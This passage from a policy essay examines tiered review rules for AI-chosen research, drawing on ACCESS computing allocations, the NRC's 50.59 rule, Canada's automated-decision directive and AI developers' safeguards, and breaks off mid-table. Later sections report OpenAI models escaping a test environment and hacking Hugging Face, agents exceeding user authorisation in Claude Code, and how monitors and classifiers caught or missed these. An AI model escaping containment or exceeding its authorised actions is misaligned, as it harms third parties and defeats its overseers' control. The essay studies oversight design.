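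The number of proposals is a better measure of the workload, since reviewers wouldn't have to read everything the systems write. If the 10,000 AI researchers each proposed 24 experiments a week, there would be 240,000 proposals. A thousand full-time reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, but spending four hours on each would take 24,000 reviewers. Sorting the proposals into tiers in the same proportions as in the example would reduce this to about 1,840 reviewers, which is still too many.

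The laboratory could make up the difference by shrinking the sample. The high tier would contain 6,720 projects and use 26,880 of the 40,000 hours that 1,000 reviewers can provide. The remaining time would be enough to review 3,280 of the low-tier projects, or 1.4%. That is well below 5%, but the chance of discovering a widespread problem depends almost entirely on the number of projects reviewed, not the share. Even if only one low-tier project in 1,000 would fail a review, a sample of 3,280 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. The high tier is harder to shrink. If the number of proposals grew a hundredfold and 2.8% of them still belonged there, those projects alone would occupy 67,000 reviewers. The laboratory would then have to raise its threshold, hand some of the reviewing to AI systems, or let fewer large projects start.

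People already seem to be short of time for checking. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations between early 2024 and mid-2026. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. The share of changes with no sign of AI use that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines on these changes fell to 46% of the earlier rate. On changes with signs of AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate. Bodkin and colleagues see the fall as a possible sign that reviewers are paying less attention, though reviewers may have written as many comments as before across much more code.

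*Atria Dawn* (2026) reports something similar among the developers of a recent AI system. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of those about methods. Over four weeks, however, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5, and each decision came to depend on more work than one person could inspect. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that in automated laboratories, checking a candidate discovery has become harder than producing one.

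Even if there are enough reviewers, they might not stay alert. Lermen points out that people who watch a reliable automatic process tend to stop double-checking once the first few rounds turn out fine. Tiers could help, because a larger share of the projects reviewers see would have something wrong with them. But in the invented figures above, 98 out of 100 programmes in the high tier would still be harmless, and a reviewer could easily get used to approving them.

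### The nearest published schemes

Several researchers have proposed rules that share parts of this design. Most of these rules govern what an AI agent does or claims to have found, but don't specify who decides what to investigate.

Mo's scheme comes closest in spirit to requiring explanations only for high-stakes choices. She would let agents explore freely while looking for ideas and have people step in at checkpoints. An agent reaches a checkpoint when its work moves from one stage to the next (from exploring to testing a hypothesis, for example), when its confidence drops below a set level, when it has used a certain number of computing hours or experiments, or when its output departs from the expected pattern. Review has three levels. Software checks everything for consistency, format and basic statistics, people inspect random samples and anything the software flags, and experts fully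 evaluate high-stakes claims. Agents with a long record of verified work in a field get lighter oversight.

These checkpoints would work well as triggers for re-rating. But Mo's scheme increases human scrutiny when an agent is about to assert a finding, so a dangerous experiment that leads to no striking claim might never get a full review, and one that does might get it only after the experiment is over. Mo also worries that compulsory logging could discourage researchers from exploratory work, and suggests that such work may need exemptions. The tiered proposal could exempt exploratory work from explanation but not from record-keeping, because without records reviewers would have nothing to sample and nobody would notice a result that called for re-rating.

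In May 2026, scientists, companies and officials met in Singapore to agree on AI safety priorities. They included human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, people make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A person might approve an action beforehand, monitor the agent as it works, or review actions in batches. Agents that prove reliable can earn more freedom.

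That applies the same idea of proportion to actions. Such a rule works well when the danger lies in a single step, such as deleting a database or releasing a chemical. But a research direction can be dangerous even when every step is routine. Ordering common reagents, growing cells and running a standard test may each look harmless to someone who doesn't know the project's aim.

The most detailed rule comes from software engineering. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes three tiers for AI agents that write code at banks and other regulated companies. If a task affects something that regulators want people to control, such as approving loans, a person must approve both the agent's approach, before it writes anything, and the finished code. The middle tier covers code that customers use directly, as well as code that affects them indirectly if it involves personal data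 or its effects can't be reversed. The agent writes and tests this code on its own, and a person approves the release. Internal tools are released automatically and monitored afterwards.

Kang wants uncertain cases to move up a tier, but his procedure doesn't always do this. It checks for uncertainty only after sending customer-facing code to the middle tier, so a task that might belong in the top tier can get its final rating before the check. A tiered system for research should check how certain the rating is before assigning any of the lower tiers.

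Kang's re-rating rules deliberately make it easier for a task to move up than down. A task moves up immediately after an anomaly, a security incident or an expansion in scope. To move down, it needs at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the agreement of compliance staff. This asymmetry makes sense, but 20 is a small number. If 5% of releases had a serious fault, 20 in a row would still be clean 36% of the time.

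Kang estimates that the tiers would preserve about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents, with a range of 84% to 97%, while full human involvement in every task would preserve 45% to 65%. Kang calculated these figures from assumptions. The central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks are in the lowest tier and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in the middle tier at 85%, and 10% are in the top tier at 55%. No company has tried the scheme. Tasks are also easier to rate in Kang's main example, the Bank of Thailand's policy, because it lists the functions that require human involvement and a rater can look them up. Nobody has a comparable list for research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes surveys of how far AI developers use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as setting research priorities, training runs and deployment, but it names identifying such decisions as a difficulty.

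A few systems cover the choice of direction, but they treat every project alike. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes BLAZE, a platform on which people must approve the topic, the idea and the experiment, and later the submission and the ethics. When approving a topic, they consider whether the question is relevant, feasible and suitably narrow. The platform records each decision, who made it and why. This is close to explaining every choice, and it would face the same shortage of reviewers.

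Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, found a much easier way to get reasons for every experiment. Before each run, their agent, which develops control software for spacecraft, has to fill in a form with a hypothesis, the mechanism it expects, a comparison with the best earlier run and a numerical result that would count as failure. No person has to approve the form. The agent can search quickly and optimistically because a separate audit repeats its best result with new random seeds before anyone relies on it.

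The form shows that reading an explanation often takes more effort than writing it. A laboratory could therefore require explanations for low-tier work too and still have a tiered system, as long as nobody had to check them before the run. Reviewers of the random sample would then have a prediction the system made before it knew the answer, which is more informative than a justification it wrote afterwards. The requirement might still lead the system to make worse choices, so it would be worth testing on a few projects before applying it to all.

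An agent in a University of Toronto laboratory has already worked under something like a tiered rule. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had it measure the products of 28 small reactions to find which oxidant produced the most dye. A researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the number of measurements and the samples the agent could use. Within those limits, the agent decided what to measure next without asking. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

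The researcher had asked for every sample to be measured, so the agent could choose the order and the repeats but couldn't skip any. Liu and colleagues therefore tested its judgment separately, by replaying the stored data and letting it choose which samples to measure. It found the best one at about the seventh measurement, while a random order took 14.5 on average. In both cases a person had set the question, and the options were few and safe. Still, the agent chose experiments well without justifying each one.

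The weak point was re-rating a project when it changed. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without going through the approval step. The change did no harm, because the agent used exactly 20 measurements. In a project involving a pathogen or a large computing budget, the same shortcut would let the stakes rise above the project's tier without the rater reviewing it again.

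## Tiered justification rules outside AI research

Governments and research funders have long asked people to justify large or risky projects more fully than small ones. The US programme ACCESS does this when it allocates computing time, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when power plants want to run experiments, and the Canadian government when its departments automate decisions about people. Applying their experience to AI-chosen research is an argument by analogy, because their applicants are people and organisations that can lose a grant, a licence or a reputation, and nobody designed these rules for a system that proposes dozens of experiments a week.

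### Computing time for academic research

ACCESS gives researchers at US institutions time on supercomputers and other shared equipment, much of it funded by the National Science Foundation. It awards all but the largest amounts in credits, which researchers exchange for time on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Project Types* divides requests into four tiers by size:

| Tier | Credits | Main document | Review | Requests accepted |
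|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short summary | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Expert panel | Any time |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | Ten pages | Expert panel | Twice a year |

ACCESS gives inconsistent page limits for the Accelerate tier. The range is three to five pages in its general policy, but the maximum is three in both *Project Types* and the application instructions in *Prepare Requests*. Three pages is the safe length because it meets both limits.

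Higher tiers require different information as well as more of it. A Discover applicant describes the project's aims and the kind of machine it needs. An Accelerate applicant also lists the planned computations, estimates the resources they will use and shows that the team can carry them out. At the top tier, the applicant has to justify the number of runs and supply timings, usually from test runs on the requested machine. Reviewers can reject a proposal that lacks those timings.

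A researcher normally has to run small jobs before requesting a very large amount of computing, and ACCESS lists such testing among the purposes of its Explore tier. The tiered proposal for AI relies on the same sequence, and ACCESS shows that a working institution can organise research computing this way.

ACCESS also holds back part of each award. Projects in the three lower tiers get at most half of their credits at the start. To receive the rest, the researcher sends a progress report of up to three pages on what the project has done, how it used the machines and how it will finish. A project that outgrows its tier can move up, but the new proposal has to describe the progress so far, and ACCESS subtracts the credits already used from the first instalment. A researcher who had spent all 400,000 Explore credits and moved to Discover would initially get

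(1,500,000 ÷ 2) − 400,000 = 350,000 credits

This is a simple form of re-rating. Work stops when the credits run out, and someone looks at the project before it gets more. ACCESS says it holds firm to its limits because small requests are so easy to submit. In the Toronto chemistry experiment, by contrast, the researcher raised the limit on measurements without repeating the approval step.

It also requires researchers to combine closely related work. A researcher can generally have one project for each grant that has passed expert review, and close collaborators should submit a single request. Someone without such a grant has to put all their research into one project. Nobody can move credits between projects. These rules make it harder to avoid review by splitting a large project. An AI laboratory would need similar rules, though an AI system's experiments aren't already grouped by grant.

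ACCESS has an easier job than an AI laboratory would, because it measures stakes almost entirely in computing time. Software can count credits, so two raters will agree on whether a request exceeds 400,000. None of the four review criteria (method, research plan, efficient use of the machines and fit with the supporting grant) concerns what might happen if the research succeeded. A project that used a few thousand credits to design a dangerous virus would fall into the lowest tier, and any review of its dangers would have to come from other rules, such as the US rules on dangerous biology.

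The light review of small projects also relies on a heavier review that has often happened elsewhere. If a funder's experts have already approved the science, ACCESS checks only whether the computing suits it, so a one-page Discover proposal may rest on a grant application that a panel discussed for hours. Without that approval, ACCESS assesses the merit of the research itself, in more or less detail depending on the size of the request.

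An AI system's cheap experiments would have no such backing unless a person had approved the programme they belonged to. A laboratory could approve a programme once, with a full explanation of its aim, and then let the system choose experiments within it. The Toronto researcher worked with the agent in roughly this way. Approving the whole programme would give reviewers a chance to notice a dangerous aim that no single experiment reveals, but would also limit the system to questions that a person already thought worth asking.

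Speed is another difference. ACCESS typically decides on requests in the lower three tiers within two weeks, which is quick for a university research group, but a system that proposed 24 experiments a week would have 48 waiting by then. For the top tier, the deadline for awards starting on 1 April 2026 was 31 January, and a researcher who missed it had to wait for awards starting on 1 October. An AI laboratory could perhaps tolerate that delay for a year-long training programme, but it would have to let work in its lowest tier begin at once.

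ACCESS reports that poor justification of the requested resources is the main reason its reviewers cut or refuse large requests. So the reviewers act on what applicants write. But this doesn't show that the refused projects would have wasted the computing time, or that ACCESS gets better research from its machines than it would by giving every applicant an equal share.

### Nuclear plants that approve their own experiments

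Nuclear plants are a harder test of tiering because a cheap experiment there can have enormous consequences. The US rule 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows the operator of a licensed plant to run some experiments without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The rule depends on a document called the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment, the limits within which it should work, and the calculations showing that it could withstand various accidents. An operator can change the plant or its procedures, or run a test that the report doesn't describe, as long as the plant's technical specifications (operating limits that form part of the licence) stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs the NRC's approval beforehand if the change would:

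1. make an accident that the report covers more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a failure of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of a covered accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of a covered equipment failure more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover;
6. create the possibility of an equipment failure with a result that the report doesn't cover;
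7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material, such as the metal casing around the fuel; or
8. depart from the methods of calculation that the report used to show that the plant was safe.

Suppose engineers want to run a backup cooling pump faster than the report describes, to see how much it vibrates. If the test could wear the pump enough to make it noticeably less reliable in an emergency, it meets the second criterion and the operator has to ask first. If the engineers can show that the wear would be negligible, and the test meets none of the other criteria, they can go ahead.

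Meeting any one criterion is enough to require approval, however well the experiment does on the other seven. That suits a field in which a single bad feature can cause a disaster. The eighth criterion is also worth copying. Without it, an operator could make a change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. An AI laboratory could likewise place in the high tier any experiment that changes how projects are rated, even if it takes only a few minutes of computing.

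#### Explaining the rating instead of the choice

Even when an experiment doesn't need approval, the operator must explain why in a written evaluation. It must keep records of tests for five years and records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of each change and test, with a summary of the evaluation.

This evaluation explains the rating rather than the choice. The engineers in the pump example have to show that the test wouldn't make the pump less reliable, but they don't have to defend their interest in its vibration. The tiered proposal could use the same distinction. In the earlier Korean web pages example, the system would write that the experiment needs about three processor hours, works on a copy of the data and has no internet access. It wouldn't have to explain why it picked Korean or set the cutoff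 at 200 tokens.

A reviewer could check each of those statements against the laboratory's logs. Since the system could still follow a hunch, such a note might also avoid much of the loss of accuracy that Mule and colleagues found when their model had to write out its reasoning. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Under the nuclear rule, however, the organisation that wants to run the experiment also rates it, whereas the tiered proposal sensibly separates the two jobs. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal to change the rule, the NRC developed the present version in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. These operators had trained engineers and worked under a licence, but they still disagreed about which changes needed approval. AI systems rating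 their own research would have much less to guide them.

#### The 2026 proposal to loosen the rule

The text in force on 9 July 2026 had not been amended since December 2024, but a proposal the NRC published in July 2026 would loosen the rule. To show that a change meets neither of the first two criteria, operators could use a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to a serious accident. They could also change some calculation methods without prior approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods. The NRC argues that the present rule can discourage operators from adopting more accurate models, because using them may require a licence amendment.

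*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the numerical limits. A single change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, or one extra case in two million years of operation. The total frequency would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ per year, or one case in 10,000 years. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

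The limit on the total fixes a weakness in the existing criteria. At present, the safety report counts as including the changes that earlier evaluations have led to, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as it now stands. A long series of minimal increases could then add up to a large one, although the seventh criterion still protects the limits on the barriers. With a limit on the total, the operator eventually has to stop. If a plant began with an estimated frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the number of changes it could make at the maximum size would be about

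(10⁻⁴ − 6 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 80

A laboratory could use a running total of this kind to catch harm that builds up over many small experiments. In the Korean example, the laboratory could let the system remove pages without explanation until the trained model's error on Korean had risen by, say, 2% from its starting level. The next cut would then need an explanation, even if it made almost no difference by itself. This only works for harms that someone has thought to measure.

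The advisory committee generally supports the NRC's proposal but is wary of what it calls "licensee self-approvals". The operator would also have to show that a change preserved the plant's safety margins and overlapping layers of protection, which requires judgment as well as a risk model. NRC staff currently check such judgments when an operator applies to amend its licence. The committee therefore recommends that staff focus on these judgments in their early audits and adjust the guidance if necessary.

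Audits after the event still need people who understand reactors. The FedScoop news report *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a White House budget proposal that would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced. An AI laboratory that loosened its threshold because reviewers were scarce could have the same problem, since it would need some of those reviewers to check whether the looser threshold was safe.

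FedScoop was reporting on a separate rule about reusing test data. The NRC called that rule the first major change to its reactor regulations under a 2025 presidential order. The change to 50.59 falls under the same order, so it was still a proposal when the NRC adopted the test-data rule.

#### What a research laboratory lacks

The nuclear rule relies on comparison with a safety report that describes the plant in detail. The plant's owners want it to keep operating as it does now, and experiments are a minor part of its work. Research has no equivalent report, and much of its value lies in finding things that nobody has described. A laboratory that applied the fifth and sixth criteria literally would have no list of known accidents to consult, and might send every original idea to the reviewers.

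The laboratory could, however, write a safety report for the place where the experiments run. The report might describe isolated computers with fixed limits on processor time, copies of approved datasets, and no connection to the internet or laboratory equipment. Experiments within that description would need only a short evaluation, and any others would need approval. These limits resemble the caps in *Discovery Foundation Models*, but the laboratory would have analysed beforehand what could go wrong within them. Neither the caps nor isolation would contain a dangerous finding.

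### Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support official decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as software that decides who gets a benefit. It assigns each system one of four levels, from little or no impact on people and ecosystems at Level I to very high and often irreversible impact at Level IV.

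A questionnaire determines the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. They cover matters such as the data the system uses, how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse it. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern safeguards. The level depends on the department's score as a percentage of the maximum for risk:

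- Level I: up to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
- Level IV: 76% or more

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards reduces its risk score by 15%. For example, a system that scores 90 of the 169 points for risk, or 53%, falls in Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves down to Level II.

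The discount gives departments a reason to add safeguards. But a safeguard often makes harm less likely without making it less severe, and a lower level means less review. For research that could cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to require the safeguards and leave the project in the high tier.

Departments also have to choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they can't answer. This is cautious for safeguards, since a department gets no credit for a protection it can't confirm, but it can understate risks. If the department in the example didn't know the answers that accounted for 10 of its 90 points, the system would score 80, or 47%, and fall into Level II. The tiered proposal instead moves unclear cases up.

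Adding up points can also understate a severe risk in one area. The questions on impact carry at most 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is only Level II. A real system is unlikely to score this way, but a research project could. An experiment on a dangerous virus might use little data, simple software and no personal information. The nuclear rule, under which meeting a single criterion is enough, fits that case much better than a point total.

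The questionnaire does have a good procedure for re-rating. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, to check that the rating fits what it built. It must then review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. It also publishes the results, so outsiders can see how the department reached the rating.

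#### How the duties grow

The duties at each level have changed several times. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest amendments date from 24 June 2025. A draft of these amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), assigns the main duties as follows, though the final wording may differ:

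| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Publish how the system works in general | Also give reasons to people it refuses or takes action against | As Level II | As Level II |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert source | At least one expert source | At least two expert sources |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
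| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The general explanation describes the system's role, its data, the criteria it applies, its output and the main factors behind a decision. From Level II upwards, anyone who is refused a benefit or service, or who faces regulatory action, also gets an explanation of their own case. In the draft, this explanation has to include the factors that mattered most and how officials used the system's output.

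The duties begin at different levels, with the individual explanation at Level II, the human decision at Level III, and the second source of expert review at Level IV. A laboratory could also set a separate threshold for each duty. It might require a written prediction for a moderately expensive project, a reviewer's approval for a very expensive one, and two independent reviewers for one that nobody could undo.

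In the 2023 text, systems at Level I, the lowest tier, needed no public notice, staff training or formal approval. The 2024 draft added a plain-language notice, training suited to each person's role, and approval by an assistant deputy minister. It also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system.

The government's own reviews suggest where the directive has been difficult to apply. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies list both explanation and peer review among its challenges and risks in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. The government followed that review with new measures on both in April 2023. After the next review, it amended the directive to make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring. Under the 2024 draft, before putting a system into use, departments would send the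 Secretariat a summary of how it met the requirements. These changes suggest that writing duties for each tier was not enough, and that someone also had to check whether departments were carrying them out.

#### Why these explanations differ from a research proposal

An explanation under the directive usually comes after the decision and goes to the person affected, who may want to challenge it, whereas a research explanation goes to a reviewer before the work starts. The directive therefore gives no evidence on whether asking for reasons beforehand would stop bad projects. It does show that a general demand for a "meaningful explanation" needs to specify what the explanation must contain. If a laboratory merely told its AI systems to explain themselves, the explanations would probably be hard to compare across projects.

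The questionnaire also rates a whole system instead of each project. A single rating suits benefits software, which makes the same sort of decision thousands of times, but not a system whose research projects differ widely in their stakes. In any case, the 2024 draft excludes systems that departments use only for research and experimentation.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation has used certain high-risk AI systems to reach a decision that affects them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to an explanation if the system isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although other laws may.

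The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. European Union institutions have since worked on postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which could affect how the article applies in practice. Article 86 has a single threshold, so a system classified just below it is fully exempt from the duty to explain. In Canada, a system that scores just below Level II still comes with a published explanation of how it works.

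### What the lowest tier still requires

All three long-running systems require some documentation even at their lowest tier. An Explore applicant at ACCESS submits a summary of the planned work and a CV, and a graduate student usually also needs a signed letter from a supervisor. ACCESS also requires a final report on every project that mentions any significant departure from the plan. A nuclear operator records why its experiment needed no approval. A Canadian department publishes its answers to the questionnaire even when they lead to Level I.

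These duties mostly require people to state what the project is, who is responsible for it, why it belongs in its tier and what happened, and rarely to explain why it was the best thing to do. A low-tier project chosen by an AI could start with a description and a short justification of its tier, and end with a few lines on anything unexpected that might be a reason to reconsider the tier.

The extra work for reviewers would be small. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, 972 were in the low tier and reviewers examined a random 5% of them. If checking a rating note took five minutes, checking the notes for that sample would add about four hours to the 306-hour total. Checking all 972 notes would add 81 hours, or roughly a quarter. That might be worth doing at first, while the laboratory is still learning how often its rater makes mistakes.

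Naming a responsible person is harder. An ACCESS project has a principal investigator, and a supervisor who signs a student's letter confirms that they will guide the work. One person's name on 10,000 AI experiments would mean little. A laboratory would have to limit how many projects each person could answer for, which would bring back the shortage of human time that tiers are meant to relieve. The laboratory could reduce this burden by having people answer for whole programmes, as they do for grants.

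Reports would also have to be much more frequent. A report every 24 months suits a power plant, but a system running 24 experiments a week would complete about 2,500 in that time. A weekly summary would cover 24. Reading the experiments together could reveal a pattern that can't be seen in any single one, such as a steady loss of Korean text.

ACCESS's practice of releasing half the credits first may be the easiest of these duties to transfer to AI systems, because it relies on the applicant's need for processor time rather than concern for its reputation or career. However, a system trained to obtain more computing could learn to write flattering progress reports, so a reviewer or a program would need to compare each report with the automatic record before releasing the remaining credits.

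## How AI developers sort their own research by risk

AI developers also apply stricter rules to some of their work than to the rest, and these rules already cover AI systems that help with the research. Such rules can govern which research a company pursues, how it runs that research, or when it releases a model. Nearly all published rules govern the last two, and most sort work by what a model can do rather than by a project's purpose.

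OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, follows this pattern. If a model's dangerous capabilities reach a threshold called High, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have reduced the risks enough. If those capabilities reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The requirements at these thresholds don't address the reasons for doing the research.

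### The training run that OpenAI held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI then found early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response.

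OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from working on any research job that could run code or reach the internet. Staff then reviewed these jobs one at a time, letting some resume under new controls and changing others before they resumed. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. After the pause, it kept its largest planned run on hold and went ahead with smaller training runs and tests to learn how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

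This is the closest a developer has publicly come to treating a large project differently because of its stakes. As in the tiered proposal, OpenAI used evidence from small runs to make a decision about a large one. But it was assessing whether the run would be safe, not whether it was worth its cost. The hold determined when the project could run and didn't affect the choice of project.

OpenAI's research vice-president, Amelia Glaese, said that requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The strictest security rules apply to work with Astra, work with models built for cybersecurity, and all other cyber-related work, so a project's subject can put it in the top tier even if the model is weak. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first, which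 gave it priority over other projects, but only during the move.

The incident also exposed a weakness in how OpenAI had sorted its work. It had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the highest-risk activities, and it didn't monitor every job in which a model used tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors, they raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the escape. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

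OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. It can monitor this much because people see only what the automated systems flag.

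### Safety reviews between stages

By November 2026, OpenAI had organised its safeguards around three stages, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes as research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's staff for practical work, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's behaviour, so it relies on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that staff can later give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model behaving well.

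These reviews resemble re-rating, since a model is reviewed again before it gains new powers. But they happen when a model moves between stages, so a research project that stayed inside the isolated environment would never trigger one, however strange its direction.

OpenAI's safety cases are closer to the explanations that the tiered proposal would require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable, and other industries such as aviation use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, but two months later it listed them among the processes it had introduced, which leaves some doubt about how closely the current documents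 meet that standard. Like a nuclear operator's written evaluation, a safety case addresses only whether the work is safe, so it can be sound even if the research wastes computing power.

### How much Google DeepMind's researchers delegate

At Google DeepMind, people still make most of the choices the tiered proposal covers. The Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises the safety report that the company issued with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff delegated 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. A person still had to steer or contribute to the other 88% or so.

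The 88% figure describes how people and agents divide the coding, and DeepMind has no rule that keeps it at that level. It is a poor guide to who chooses the research. If an agent proposed an experiment and a researcher corrected one line of its code, the change would count towards the 88%. If a researcher chose the experiment and left all the coding to an agent, it would count towards the 12%. DeepMind also found that people remain essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. That finding is more relevant, but it rests on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, who may not see every small choice an agent makes.

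In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the 217-page report added an assessment of how far DeepMind has automated its own research. DeepMind, like OpenAI, bases its thresholds on a model's capabilities. Mowshowitz observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then form an overall judgment, which he thinks works only if the company follows the spirit of its rules.

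### How Anthropic sorts an agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and it introduced an automatic sorter with three tiers. The sorter allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can undo them. A classifier, which is another AI model, checks everything else and blocks actions that look destructive, weaken security or go beyond what the user authorised.

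The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and tool outputs, it was worse at spotting unauthorised actions. This somewhat supports keeping arguments out of the description that a rater sees.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use, but it let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

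Human approval did much worse in a later experiment, which Anthropic describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped only six of the commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

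The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent needs fewer interruptions. Still, the decline within sessions is what we would expect from approval fatigue. Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan is more like a research direction than a single command is, so the higher rejection rate is encouraging for a rule requiring people to review a few large choices. The rate doesn't show that users reject the right plans, and many may object to a plan's style or scope rather than to any danger in it.

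Anthropic uses the automatic sorter by default for its own staff's work in Claude Code. In one case, it stopped Claude from deleting jobs, which would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training. The sorter controls how research runs, so in the Korean example it might stop a system from destroying the original web pages, but it would not check why the system had picked Korean. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

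### Who reviews what, and how late

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried to work out how such controls fit together. The team, from the University of Oxford, the safety organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, used public documents to model a typical developer whose agents write code and do research. They describe these checks:

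| Reviewer | What they review | When |
|---|---|---|
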